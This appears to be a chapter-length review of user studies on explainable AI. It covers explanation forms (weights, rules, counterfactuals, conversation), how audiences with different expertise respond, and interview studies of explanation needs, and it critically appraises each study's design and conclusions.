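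For weights, CoXAM measures how clearly the attributes point to one answer by dividing the absolute value of their summed contributions by the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Contributions of +3 and +2 give $5/5=1$, and the choice is quick and fairly reliable. Contributions of +3 and −2 give $1/5=0.2$, and the choice is slower and more error-prone.

CoXAM chooses among strategies by weighing accuracy against time. The value of a strategy is

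$$V=U-\gamma T,$$

where $U$ is the probability that it gives the right answer, $T$ is the time it is expected to take, and $\gamma$ is how much the person minds spending time. The model assumes that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two.

After the researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant, its accuracy in forward simulation typically differed from people's by 1.8 percentage points across the 12 conditions. In counterfactual simulation, the typical difference was 5.5 points. In the fitted model, judging wines by the direction of each attribute was right 73 per cent of the time, while rough arithmetic was right only 48 per cent of the time, probably because wine involves larger numbers. For mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 63 per cent against 53. According to the fitted model, people given rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of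 counterfactual trials, even though this was the least accurate strategy.

CoXAM reproduced participants' accuracy, but the researchers had tuned it to those same people, so the match is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction made in advance would be. The participants' strategies in the main experiment are also CoXAM's estimates, because nobody recorded what those participants were thinking. The paper recommends using CoXAM to suggest why an explanation might fail, and then checking those reasons with real users.

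### "Would have been" against "because"

Counterfactual explanations have attracted particular interest, with more than 100 published methods for generating them. *Features of Explainability* compared them with causal explanations, using an imaginary app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The 127 participants saw details of a drinker, such as weight and units of alcohol, and guessed the app's answer. They then saw the correct answer with one of three sentences:

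- **Counterfactual:** John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- **Causal:** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **Description:** John is over the limit.

After 40 cases like this, participants predicted the app's answers for 40 more with no feedback or explanation. Over both parts, accuracy averaged 63.6 per cent with counterfactuals, 61.4 per cent with causal explanations and 59.0 per cent with descriptions. Only the difference between counterfactuals and descriptions was significant. People who saw counterfactuals were clearly more satisfied than those who saw causal explanations, and trusted the app more.

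The two explanations contained different information. The counterfactual showed participants the app's answer for two cases, John with 4 units and John with 3, so they could tell roughly where his limit lay. The causal sentence pointed to one number they could already see in the table, which may be why people found it unsatisfying.

The type of feature mattered more than the form of the explanation. People were most accurate on questions about gender or whether the drinker's stomach was full, and they improved on these questions with practice. They did not improve on questions about weight, units or drinking time. Gender and stomach fullness had only two values, while the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different drinking times. The amount of alcohol that puts someone over the limit also depends on their weight, so a sentence about one feature of one drinker is hard to apply to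 another drinker.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the two forms more closely. Their counterfactuals referred to drinking "more" or "fewer" units and their causal explanations to "many" or "few", so neither gave an exact figure. They also tested people on an unfamiliar subject, without changing the underlying logic, by presenting the same cases as decisions about chemical safety. Weight in kilograms, for instance, became an occupational exposure limit.

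In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the AI's decision in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactuals. They predicted better on the more familiar topic, averaging 66 per cent correct for drivers and 56 per cent for chemicals.

In the second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the new cases described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had seen counterfactuals more often made decisions that matched the AI's. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals make people think about two possibilities, what happened and what could have happened, and that this is more useful when the decision is their own.

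The detailed results suggest another possibility, that people may have learned more from whichever explanation mentioned the bad outcome. Counterfactuals led to better decisions when the outcome was good, such as being under the limit, but causal explanations led to better decisions when it was bad. In both cases the more effective explanation mentioned being over the limit, as in "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more" and "she was over the limit because she drank a lot." If so, a designer could get much of the benefit by mentioning the bad outcome in either form.

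### Conversation against a fixed display

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether it helps to let people ask questions, so that they don't depend on a designer to choose the right form of explanation. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw the advice with no explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, a decision tree and the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

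The other three groups could get the same five kinds of explanation through a chat window. One chat used buttons and menus. Another did the same but steered people towards the features they had used in their first decision, an idea from Miller's evaluative AI. The last used the language model GPT-4 and let people type any question.

He and colleagues had expected chat to improve understanding. The paper's abstract reports that it did, but the dashboard and the chats with buttons did not differ significantly, either in how well people thought they understood or on an objective measure. On the objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all the other groups with explanations. Chat sessions also took longer, averaging 45 to 52 minutes with buttons and 62 with GPT-4, compared with 34 for the dashboard.

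For the objective measure, however, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and He and colleagues scored these against SHAP's ranking for the model. A person who understood the model but disagreed with it would therefore score badly. SHAP's ranking can also miss interactions, as it did with the two medicines. Someone who said that $B$ mattered most to the patient's prediction would lose points, although stopping $B$ flips the prediction.

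The GPT-4 group was also the most easily misled. When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with GPT-4. He and colleagues think that explanations, especially fluent conversation, gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, so that they overrated how well they understood the system.

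This may be right, but the experiment did not test it directly, because participants never had to explain how the AI worked and then rate their understanding again, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did. Consistent with the illusion, people with the dashboard or the button chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, even though they were worse at keeping their own correct answers. But the GPT-4 group, which relied on the AI's wrong answers most, did not give significantly higher ratings than the group without explanations. They may have accepted the advice because GPT-4 was persuasive or because they were tired after an hour.

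The experiment is also a limited test of explanation as conversation. The button chats offered a fixed set of questions, and the GPT-4 chat could draw only on the same five methods. The chat based on evaluative AI still came with a recommendation, which Miller proposed leaving out.

### Why no form wins everywhere

These experiments disagree about which form is best, and in several of them people's ratings did not predict their performance well. Combining forms did not reliably help. Hase and Bansal's Composite, which contained all four of the other explanations, produced no clear improvement, and people in the hybrid group of *Rules or Weights?* had to learn two accounts of the same network.

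A short explanation can represent only part of a model's behaviour, and each form leaves out a different part. Weights suit a model in which each feature pushes the output steadily in one direction, while a tree suits one that has thresholds or features that matter only in combination. A small tree could reproduce all four predictions of the two-medicine model, but no pair of weights could. The best form also depends on what people have to do with the explanation. Someone who can keep a tree on the screen may do well with it, while someone who has to remember it may do better with a few weights.

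Explanations that look identical can differ in how much they help. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of models that priced Airbnb listings, all as the same kind of bar chart. The bars came from SHAP for some people and from the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression) for others, while a placebo control group saw random bars. Participants chose which of two models would be more accurate. The experiment used a "dense" set of 19 numerical features and a "sparse" set that added eight more, mostly categorical.

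| Source of the bars | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge did best on the dense data and worst on the sparse data, where SHAP did best. The differences on the dense data were small, and nobody did much better than guessing. The number of bars had no detectable effect.

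People who saw the random bars, which contained no information about the models, were still right 60 per cent of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people ignored the bars and chose whichever model had the smaller error on the example they were shown, which would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples. The random bars are therefore a better baseline than chance for SHAP's 69.5 per cent, and they reduce its advantage from almost 20 points to about nine.

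## Experiments that compare audiences

People can bring three kinds of knowledge to an explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to Ann, who is self-employed, and the explanation is a list of SHAP scores with her late payment at the top. A loan officer knows the subject, so she can judge whether one late payment is a good reason to refuse someone. A data scientist who has never worked in a bank knows machine learning, including that the scores depend on a baseline and can hide interactions. The engineer who maintains the model knows this particular system, and she may remember that its training data included almost no self-employed people.

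A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The loan officer may not realise that the scores depend on a baseline, and the data scientist may not notice that a reason makes no financial sense. A finding about "experts" therefore applies only to the kind of knowledge that distinguished them from the other participants.

### People with and without a background in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. An earlier paper, *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), reported that people with and without a technical background differed in how understandable they found a system's explanations and how much confidence they had in it.

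Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but "thought out loud" differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, one just announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed only numbers.

All three robots used the same algorithm, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action. The numbers were these estimates, called Q-values, and the robot always took the action with the highest one. But the numbers had no labels, and nobody told participants what they measured or which action each belonged to. The everyday reasons came from a separate system that generated what a person might have said in the robot's place. They were plausible but did not describe the calculation that caused the move.

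After watching each of the three robots succeed once and fail once, participants ranked them on five qualities. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons about equally high. The table compares their rankings of the other two. A figure of 2 means that people without an AI background had twice the students' odds of giving a higher rank, and 0.5 means that they had half the odds.

| Quality | Robot that announced its moves | Robot that displayed numbers |
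|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.09 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the robot | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Intelligence | 1.96 | 0.65 (not significant) |
| Friendliness | 2.83 | 0.44 (not significant) |

The two columns partly repeat the same result because participants could not give ties, so a group that ranked the announcing robot higher had to rank another robot lower.

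The students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the one with numbers, but ranked the one with numbers as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as evidence that the robot used an algorithm, although all three robots used the same algorithm. They also thought the numbers would help them debug the robot, even when they could not say what the numbers meant.

Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". As a group, people without an AI background preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no significant preference. They liked being able to check that the robot did what it said.

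Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". This seems right for the people who thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. It is less clearly right for the students, because the numbers did determine the robot's moves. A few students worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number, and anyone who also knew which number belonged to which action could have predicted every move. But nobody could tell from the numbers why the robot expected more reward from one action than another, so they would have been less useful for debugging than many students assumed.

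The study measured how people perceived the explanations. It did not test whether they understood the robots, and no one had to predict a robot's move. The most popular explanation had the weakest connection to the cause of the robot's behaviour, so a designer who relied on these rankings would choose plausible reasons over correct ones for both audiences.

### The same explanations on a familiar and an unfamiliar subject

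Knowledge of the subject is easier to study, because an experimenter can change the subject instead of the people. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used one task that people thought they knew something about and one that was unfamiliar. In the familiar task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the unfamiliar task, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about the subject of the familiar task.

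Each person made 32 predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer. Some saw the model's answer with no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds:

- the overall importance of each feature to the model
- the contribution of each feature to this prediction
- similar past cases
- a counterfactual.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. They found that many of the explanations achieved none of these aims on the unfamiliar task. Showing each feature's contribution achieved more of the aims on the familiar task than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals are supposed to resemble the way people explain decisions to one another, but they did not seem to help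 people judge when to trust the model on the familiar task.

A follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and a second type of model. Feature contributions still did well on the familiar subject, even when the model was complex.

One plausible reason is that people can check a feature's contribution only if they have some idea of what it should be. Someone who reads that a defendant's many earlier convictions raised the predicted risk can compare this with what they believe about crime. If they read that an area's elevation lowered the predicted chance of spruce, they may have nothing to compare it with.

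But the two tasks differed in their features and stakes as well as in familiarity, and people may have had stronger feelings about defendants than about trees. The forest experiment also had fewer participants, about 112 per explanation compared with 156, so it was more likely to miss a small benefit. And people may have known less about the familiar subject than they thought, as the illusion of explanatory depth suggests.

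Celar and Byrne avoided some of these problems by presenting the same cases as either drink-driving or chemical safety. People were more accurate on the drink-driving version, which makes it more likely that familiarity itself helps.

### Birdwatchers and incorrect explanations

Knowledge of a subject might also help people notice when an explanation is wrong. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. The researchers first used a six-bird test to divide participants into experts and non-experts. This is better than asking people how much they know, since many would misjudge it.

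Each participant then named the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and explanation. The answer and explanation were both correct in three cases, only the answer was correct in three, only the explanation in three, and neither in three. Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird's markings, such as its yellow belly, striped breast and grey head. Others saw the three photographs that the system treated as most similar.

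Morrison and colleagues measured two ways in which people can rely on an AI system appropriately. The first applies when a person's own answer is wrong and the AI's is right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases in which the person is wrong at first and the AI is right}}.$$

The other, relative self-reliance, is how often people keep their own answer when they are right at first and the AI is wrong.

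These measures are hard to compare between experts and non-experts because the two groups contribute different cases. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 birds. An expert who could name five of those six would have five chances to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but a beginner who could name none would have no chances, so their self-reliance could not be calculated. The comparison of self-reliance therefore leaves out the least knowledgeable people and may make non-experts look more discerning than they are.

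Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both influenced how people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. They also warn that explanations can deceive people. In a follow-up, *Imperfections of XAI*, the same group found that people's cognitive style also affected their decisions with different forms of explanation.

In this study, a sentence counted as correct if it accurately described the species that the AI had named, whether or not the AI had used those features. For example, the AI correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler, but the sentence described a grey head, which Cerulean Warblers do not have. An expert could notice that error, but neither an expert nor a beginner could tell whether the AI had looked at the head. Knowledge of birds helps people check whether the reasons for an answer are good (justification, in Miller's sense),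 but not what caused the answer.

An explanation could also be incorrect by this definition and still be useful. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three of the similar photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect because it did not match the AI's answer. The photographs were unlabelled, so a beginner could see that the birds looked alike but could not identify them. Someone who recognised Tennessee Warblers could have used the explanation to correct the AI.

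The AI was also less reliable in the experiment than in ordinary use. It had correctly identified 86 per cent of the 1,864 photographs from which the researchers chose, but it was wrong about half of those that participants saw. People who noticed how often it was wrong may have become more suspicious of its explanations than they would be of those from a bird-identification app.

### Doctors reading X-rays

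Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared doctors with different amounts of training in reading X-rays. They gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. People had written all the advice, and it was sometimes wrong. Some doctors believed it came from an AI system, and others believed it came from a radiologist.

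The radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought an AI system had produced it, but the other doctors did not. Wrong advice still made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, whether or not they thought it came from an AI system.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) classes this experiment as a "one-step workflow", in which participants see the advice at the same time as the case. In a two-step workflow, like Wang and Yin's, they answer alone first. In a one-step workflow, which the first two apartment-price experiments also used, a doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same answer without it. Comparing doctors who received right advice with doctors who received wrong advice can show that the advice had an effect on average, but not which doctors changed their minds.

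In a later study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that was always correct this time. Some doctors also received an explanation in the form of marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Doctors were most accurate when the advice had both these marks and an AI label. Doctors who were not radiologists benefited considerably more than radiologists did.

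These doctors may have needed the marks because they did not know where to look. They also had more room to improve, since a radiologist who already sees the problem gains nothing from a mark around it. The advice was always right, so a doctor could have done well by copying it. The marks may just have made doctors more likely to copy the advice, in which case they would do harm when the advice was wrong.

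### When even the experts lack the concept

In these studies, experts had words for everything in the explanation. But a model that performs better than any person might use ideas that no expert has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. They then tried to teach the ideas to grandmasters.

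They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a weighted combination of its units. They looked for new concepts in four steps:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the network's activity along both lines.
2. They searched for a direction with higher values along the preferred line than along the rejected one, favouring directions that involved few units.
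3. They kept directions that matched AlphaZero's games better than they matched human games, since these were more likely to be new to people.
4. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept. If it learned to choose the stronger version's moves in other positions of that kind, they considered the concept teachable.

Step 4 uses a program in place of a human student, so it can show that the examples contain something learnable, but not that a person could learn it.

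Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal descriptions of the concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

The result is encouraging for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand what networks learn, but only four people took part, and there was no comparison group that studied ordinary chess solutions instead of AlphaZero's. The four might have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because they realised that the answers tended to be surprising and began to look for surprising moves. Even a grandmaster who did learn something may have learned a pattern that only resembles AlphaZero's, since choosing the same move is a form of forward simulation, and people can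 pass such tests for the wrong reasons.

The study also provides little evidence about less skilled players. Grandmasters can see what a few moves achieve, but a beginner would probably also need someone to explain the solution. In this case, an explanation by example may work only for people who already know the subject well.

### Why groups by background are hard to compare

Experimenters can randomly assign people to see an explanation, but not to have a particular background, such as training in radiology. Ehsan and colleagues checked that their two groups were similar in age and education, but acknowledge that the groups could still differ in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. The students had chosen to study AI, perhaps because they already liked numbers. They had also just taken exams on the type of algorithm that controlled the robots. The experiment therefore can't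 separate the effects of the course from the effects of traits that lead people to take it.

Randomising the explanation within each group solves part of the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that marks on an X-ray raise radiologists' accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent and other doctors' accuracy from 60 to 72 per cent. Each gain is a real effect of the marks if chance decided who saw them. The difference between the gains is

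$$(72-60)-(82-80)=10$$

percentage points. This shows that the marks helped one group more, which is enough if a hospital wants to know whom to give them to. It doesn't show that training in radiology causes the difference, since radiologists may also differ from emergency doctors in how quickly they work or how they feel about AI.

Specialists are also hard to recruit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment on assessing how stroke survivors move, which compared seven therapists with ten lay people. With groups this small, one unusual therapist could change the result.

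Knowledge of a particular system is the easiest of the three kinds to assign at random, because people can acquire some of it in minutes. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the students might have expected less of the numbers if they had known how little Q-values explain. Researchers could test this in another experiment by telling only half of the students about that limit. They could also label the numbers for some participants and then ask everyone to predict the robot's next move.

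### Tailoring explanations to the audience

Many researchers conclude that each audience needs its own explanation. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates this with a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that the right answer depended on what the reporter already knew, because every answer could lead to another "why?". Slugoski and colleagues found that speakers in everyday conversation also adapt their explanations to what the listener already knows.

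The X-ray study gives this view some support, since the same marks helped one group of doctors much more than the other. But *The Who in XAI* shows the danger of tailoring explanations to what people like. A designer who followed its results might give engineers unlabelled numbers because engineers respect them. Ehsan and colleagues suggest giving a reason in words and letting people open the numbers behind it. This would suit both groups better if the reason is correct and the numbers are labelled.

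Designers can also tailor explanations too finely. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that gender and education can affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust a system, but questions in its subtitle whether personalisation is a "rabbit hole". Differences in preference between education levels are a poor reason to build separate explanations unless understanding differs too.

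Expertise may also hinder understanding, because experts can read their own theories into what they see. The AI students did this when they found diagnostic information in numbers they could not interpret. A doctor could do the same with a heatmap that highlights the lung on an X-ray. She may assume that the model relied on the shadow she sees there, although it may have used something else in the same area.

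Experts can be more or less trusting than novices, however. Morrison and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which stronger players trusted an AI system less, and a manufacturing study in which more experienced practitioners accepted explanations more readily. Reading a theory into an explanation could produce either result, depending on whether the explanation seems to fit the theory.

Researchers can build the same bias into their tests. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) examined seven ways of making heatmaps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If the input is a painting of Adam and Eve and the word "snake", a heatmap should show which parts of the painting CLIP associates with the word. Schneider compared the heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around saints and symbols in two collections of art, and asked people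 trained in art history to judge the heatmaps.

Schneider compared heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes by drawing a second box around each heatmap's main highlighted area. She counted a match if the two boxes' overlap was at least 30 per cent of the total area they covered. The best method matched 52 per cent of the objects in one collection and 29 per cent in the other. For small objects, the figures were only 21 and 9 per cent. She concludes that the heatmaps capture some aspects of human interpretation but work better for some concepts than for others.

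A heatmap that doesn't highlight the snake may be a bad explanation, or it may correctly show that CLIP responded to something else, such as the tree. An art historian's judgement can't distinguish between these cases, and a method that always highlighted what art historians look for would score well even if it hid the model's mistakes. Similarly, the useful heatmap of the misclassified husky was the one that highlighted the snow, although an expert on dogs would expect it to highlight the animal's face.

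Knowledge of the subject can therefore help people judge whether a model's reasons are good while making it harder for them to notice what those reasons are. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by asking experts to predict the model's output when it differs from expert opinion. A radiologist who can predict the model's diagnoses only when they are correct may be relying on her own knowledge of X-rays. If she can also predict its mistakes, she has probably learned something about the model.

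## Interviews and surveys on what people want from explanations

Interviewing people and watching them work can reveal questions that no experimenter thought of and people nobody has designed explanations for. But it can't show whether the explanation someone asks for would help them.

### Kinds of knowledge and levels of need

Researchers often sort people by job title or expertise and assign needs to each group. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that this confuses what people know with what they want. A doctor and a patient might both count as "consumers" of a model's diagnosis, although they know very different things. Activists and patients may also want to find a model's mistakes, just as engineers do.

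Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge is formal if it comes from study, instrumental if it comes from using tools, and personal if it comes from experience. It can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", which means the physical and social surroundings. For a bank's lending model, the nine combinations might look like this:

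| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Experience with SHAP software | Tricks learned by building models |
| Lending | Theory of credit risk | Experience with other banking software | Having repaid a loan |
| Milieu | Research on housing discrimination | Familiarity with everyday AI products | Life in an area that banks avoid |

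People's needs from explanations have three levels. The top level consists of two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The second consists of shorter-term objectives, such as contesting a decision. The third consists of the immediate tasks people carry out to meet an objective, such as checking whether a prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives.

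Suresh and colleagues checked the framework by applying it to 58 interpretability papers. The table shows how many papers mentioned each of the framework's seven objectives.

| Objective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Debug or improve a model | 21 |
| Justify or explain actions influenced by a model | 21 |
| Comply with standards or regulations | 17 |
| Decide what to do with a model's output | 13 |
| Learn about the subject | 10 |
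| Contest a decision | 7 |
| Understand how one's data is being used | 6 |

The framework covered most of what they found, but this was a weak test because they had drawn the categories partly from the same literature. The counts show how often researchers write about each need, not how many people have it. Still, they suggest a gap in research on helping people contest decisions. The few papers on the topic mostly argued from the law that people should be able to contest decisions, and did not develop methods to help them.

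Some papers mentioned persuading the user. Suresh and colleagues left this out of their framework because they reasoned that persuasion serves a company's goals rather than a need people have themselves.

### An applicant who contests a refusal

To illustrate the framework, suppose Ann, the self-employed applicant from earlier examples, thinks the bank's model was wrong to refuse her. She has no formal knowledge of machine learning or credit risk, but she knows that a failed bank transfer caused her one late payment, which the bank does not know.

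The applicant wants to contest the bank's decision. Suresh and colleagues link this objective to assessing whether the prediction is reliable and detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour. If the bank tells her that the late payment counted against her, she can point out that a transfer failed. If it tells her that the training data included almost no self-employed people, she can argue that the prediction is unreliable. To show that the model is arbitrary, she would have to know how it treated similar applicants, and a list of her own feature scores doesn't include that information.

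Now suppose Ann accepts the refusal and wants to be approved for a loan next year. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but her objective is now to decide what to do with the model's output. A counterfactual such as "Had your income been $3,000 higher, you would have received the loan" is useful for this, though it gives her little help in contesting the refusal.

Suresh and colleagues object to counterfactuals that make applicants responsible for changing. They imagine a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused to lend, often because of the residents' race. If the bank tells her only to earn more, she can't find out whether its rule is unfair. But this objection is to the choice of feature, not to counterfactuals in general. A counterfactual about her address, such as "Had you lived two streets away, you would have received the loan", could be strong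 evidence of discrimination.

Researchers can also use the framework to decide whom to recruit for experiments. Medical students might stand in for doctors because they have some of the same formal medical knowledge. Stand-ins for Ann are harder to find, since a participant who has never been refused credit may not notice what she would.

### Sorting needs by question

Another approach is to start from what people ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products. (This is a different Miller from the one who reviewed the social science.) They showed the designers a "question bank", a list of questions that users might have about an AI system. Ann might ask several kinds:

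- **Why** did the model refuse me?
- **Why** did it **not** approve me, when it approved my neighbour?
- **What if** I paid off my credit card?
- **How** does it decide about applicants in general?

Feature attribution might answer the first of these questions, and a contrast with the neighbour might answer the second. To answer the third, the bank could run the model again with her new balance. The fourth needs a description of the whole model. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a design method, with a guide that matches types of question to types of explanation. They demonstrated the method on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

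Miller argues, however, that "why" and "why not" are often the same question, because someone who asks "why" usually has an alternative outcome in mind. A designer who answers every "why" with feature scores may therefore miss what the person wanted to know.

The evidence in *Questioning the AI* is also second-hand, because it comes from interviews with designers. Designers may hear from many users, but mostly about problems those users noticed.

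### Which qualities matter for which use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people what makes an explanation good for a particular purpose. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers chosen for their experience with investments. Participants imagined using an AI system for several purposes and rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5. The workers first had to pass a short training task on what the qualities meant.

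The table gives average ratings for three of the qualities. Here, an explanation is complete if it covers everything the AI uses or if it applies to many of the AI's outputs.

| Use | Correctness | Ease of understanding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Judging what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
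| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

Correctness mattered most overall, but people seemed more willing to give up some of it when they only wanted to judge what the AI could do. One expert said that leaving out details might help newcomers. Auditors, by contrast, were expected to put correctness and completeness ahead of ease. Liao and colleagues think researchers have neglected two qualities that participants also rated highly for every use: showing how certain the AI is and disclosing the explanation's own limits.

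Experts and workers mostly agreed on how priorities change with what an explanation is used for. They differed more on whether an explanation should be tailored to the person. Across the five uses that both groups rated, tailoring averaged 3.9 among workers and 3.2 among experts.

These are opinions about imagined situations, and some conflict with how people behave. Survey participants gave compactness one of the lowest ratings, but people in the apartment-price experiments did worst when they saw all eight coefficients. The survey participants also gave a low rating to agreement with what they already knew, although the research Miller reviewed found that people prefer explanations that agree with their beliefs. Few people would say in a survey that they want to hear what they already think. Similarly, someone asked whether an explanation should be truthful has little reason to say no.

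### What professionals said about AI systems at work

Open interviews leave more room for unexpected answers. For *Explainable AI: Roles and Stakeholders, Desirements and Challenges* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, such as command-and-control software. The researchers asked them how others had explained these systems to them and what more they needed to know.

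Only about half of the participants in a study by Hoffman and colleagues said they always wanted better explanations, though the researchers had expected everyone to want them. One participant didn't care much about the details of the algorithms, and another had never fully understood a system but had worked with it enough to trust it. Others replied at once that more knowledge would have helped in every case.

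They were also surprised that people in different jobs often wanted the same thing. Lawyers, policymakers and people who buy AI systems all needed to know about a system's biases and assumptions. Most participants had held more than one role, which supports Suresh and colleagues' case against sorting needs by job title.

Many participants preferred to "poke around", changing an input to see what happened to the output, rather than be handed a finished explanation. One did this because they had to present results to commanders and disliked using a tool they could not explain. The same person had learned more from sitting next to a developer and asking "dumb questions" than from the sales staff. Others sought out engineers or colleagues in their professional networks.

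This fits the idea of explanation as conversation, but wanting to ask questions doesn't mean people learn from the answers. Nobody tested whether the people who explored the system ended up with accurate mental models. The interviews also took place before language-model assistants were in wide use. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, the people who could question GPT-4 were the most easily misled by wrong advice, even though such an assistant might seem to offer the patient expert the interviewees wanted.

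Participants talked more about how a system works in general than about why it produced a particular output. They wanted to know what data it had learned from, whether that data matched their current situation, and under what conditions it begins to fail. LIME and SHAP mainly explain single predictions, so they leave most of this out. However, the interviewers asked how AI systems "work", which encourages general answers. A rejected applicant, who is concerned with only one prediction, might answer differently.

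The sample was also narrow. All 18 participants had postgraduate degrees, and Hoffman and colleagues recruited them through professional contacts because of their experience with AI. The researchers counted how many participants happened to mention each need, so a need that few people mentioned may still be common.

### Who gets explanations in practice

Companies often say they explain models to make them transparent to the people the models affect. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) investigated who actually received the explanations, using interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 described how their organisations had used them.

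Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who built the models, and that the engineers used them to find faults. Of the eight examples in the paper, five were for engineers and one each for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators, so none was for the people the predictions were about.

One organisation helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a model's launch, risk analysts looked at its Shapley scores to check that it used the same features a human would. The organisation hoped to show these scores to applicants eventually, but had not done so. It had found that LIME's explanations often did not match people's intuitions.

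Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation. A method that hides a model's mistakes could do well by this standard, as with Schneider's art historians.

Organisations also faced practical obstacles. An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers, by finding the past cases that had most influenced each prediction. The calculation was too slow, and it kept picking out the same highly unusual drivers, who had influenced all the model's predictions but weren't similar to other drivers. Other organisations worried that explanations might leak private data, or that a counterfactual might recommend a change nobody could make. Many had no clear idea of why they wanted explanations.

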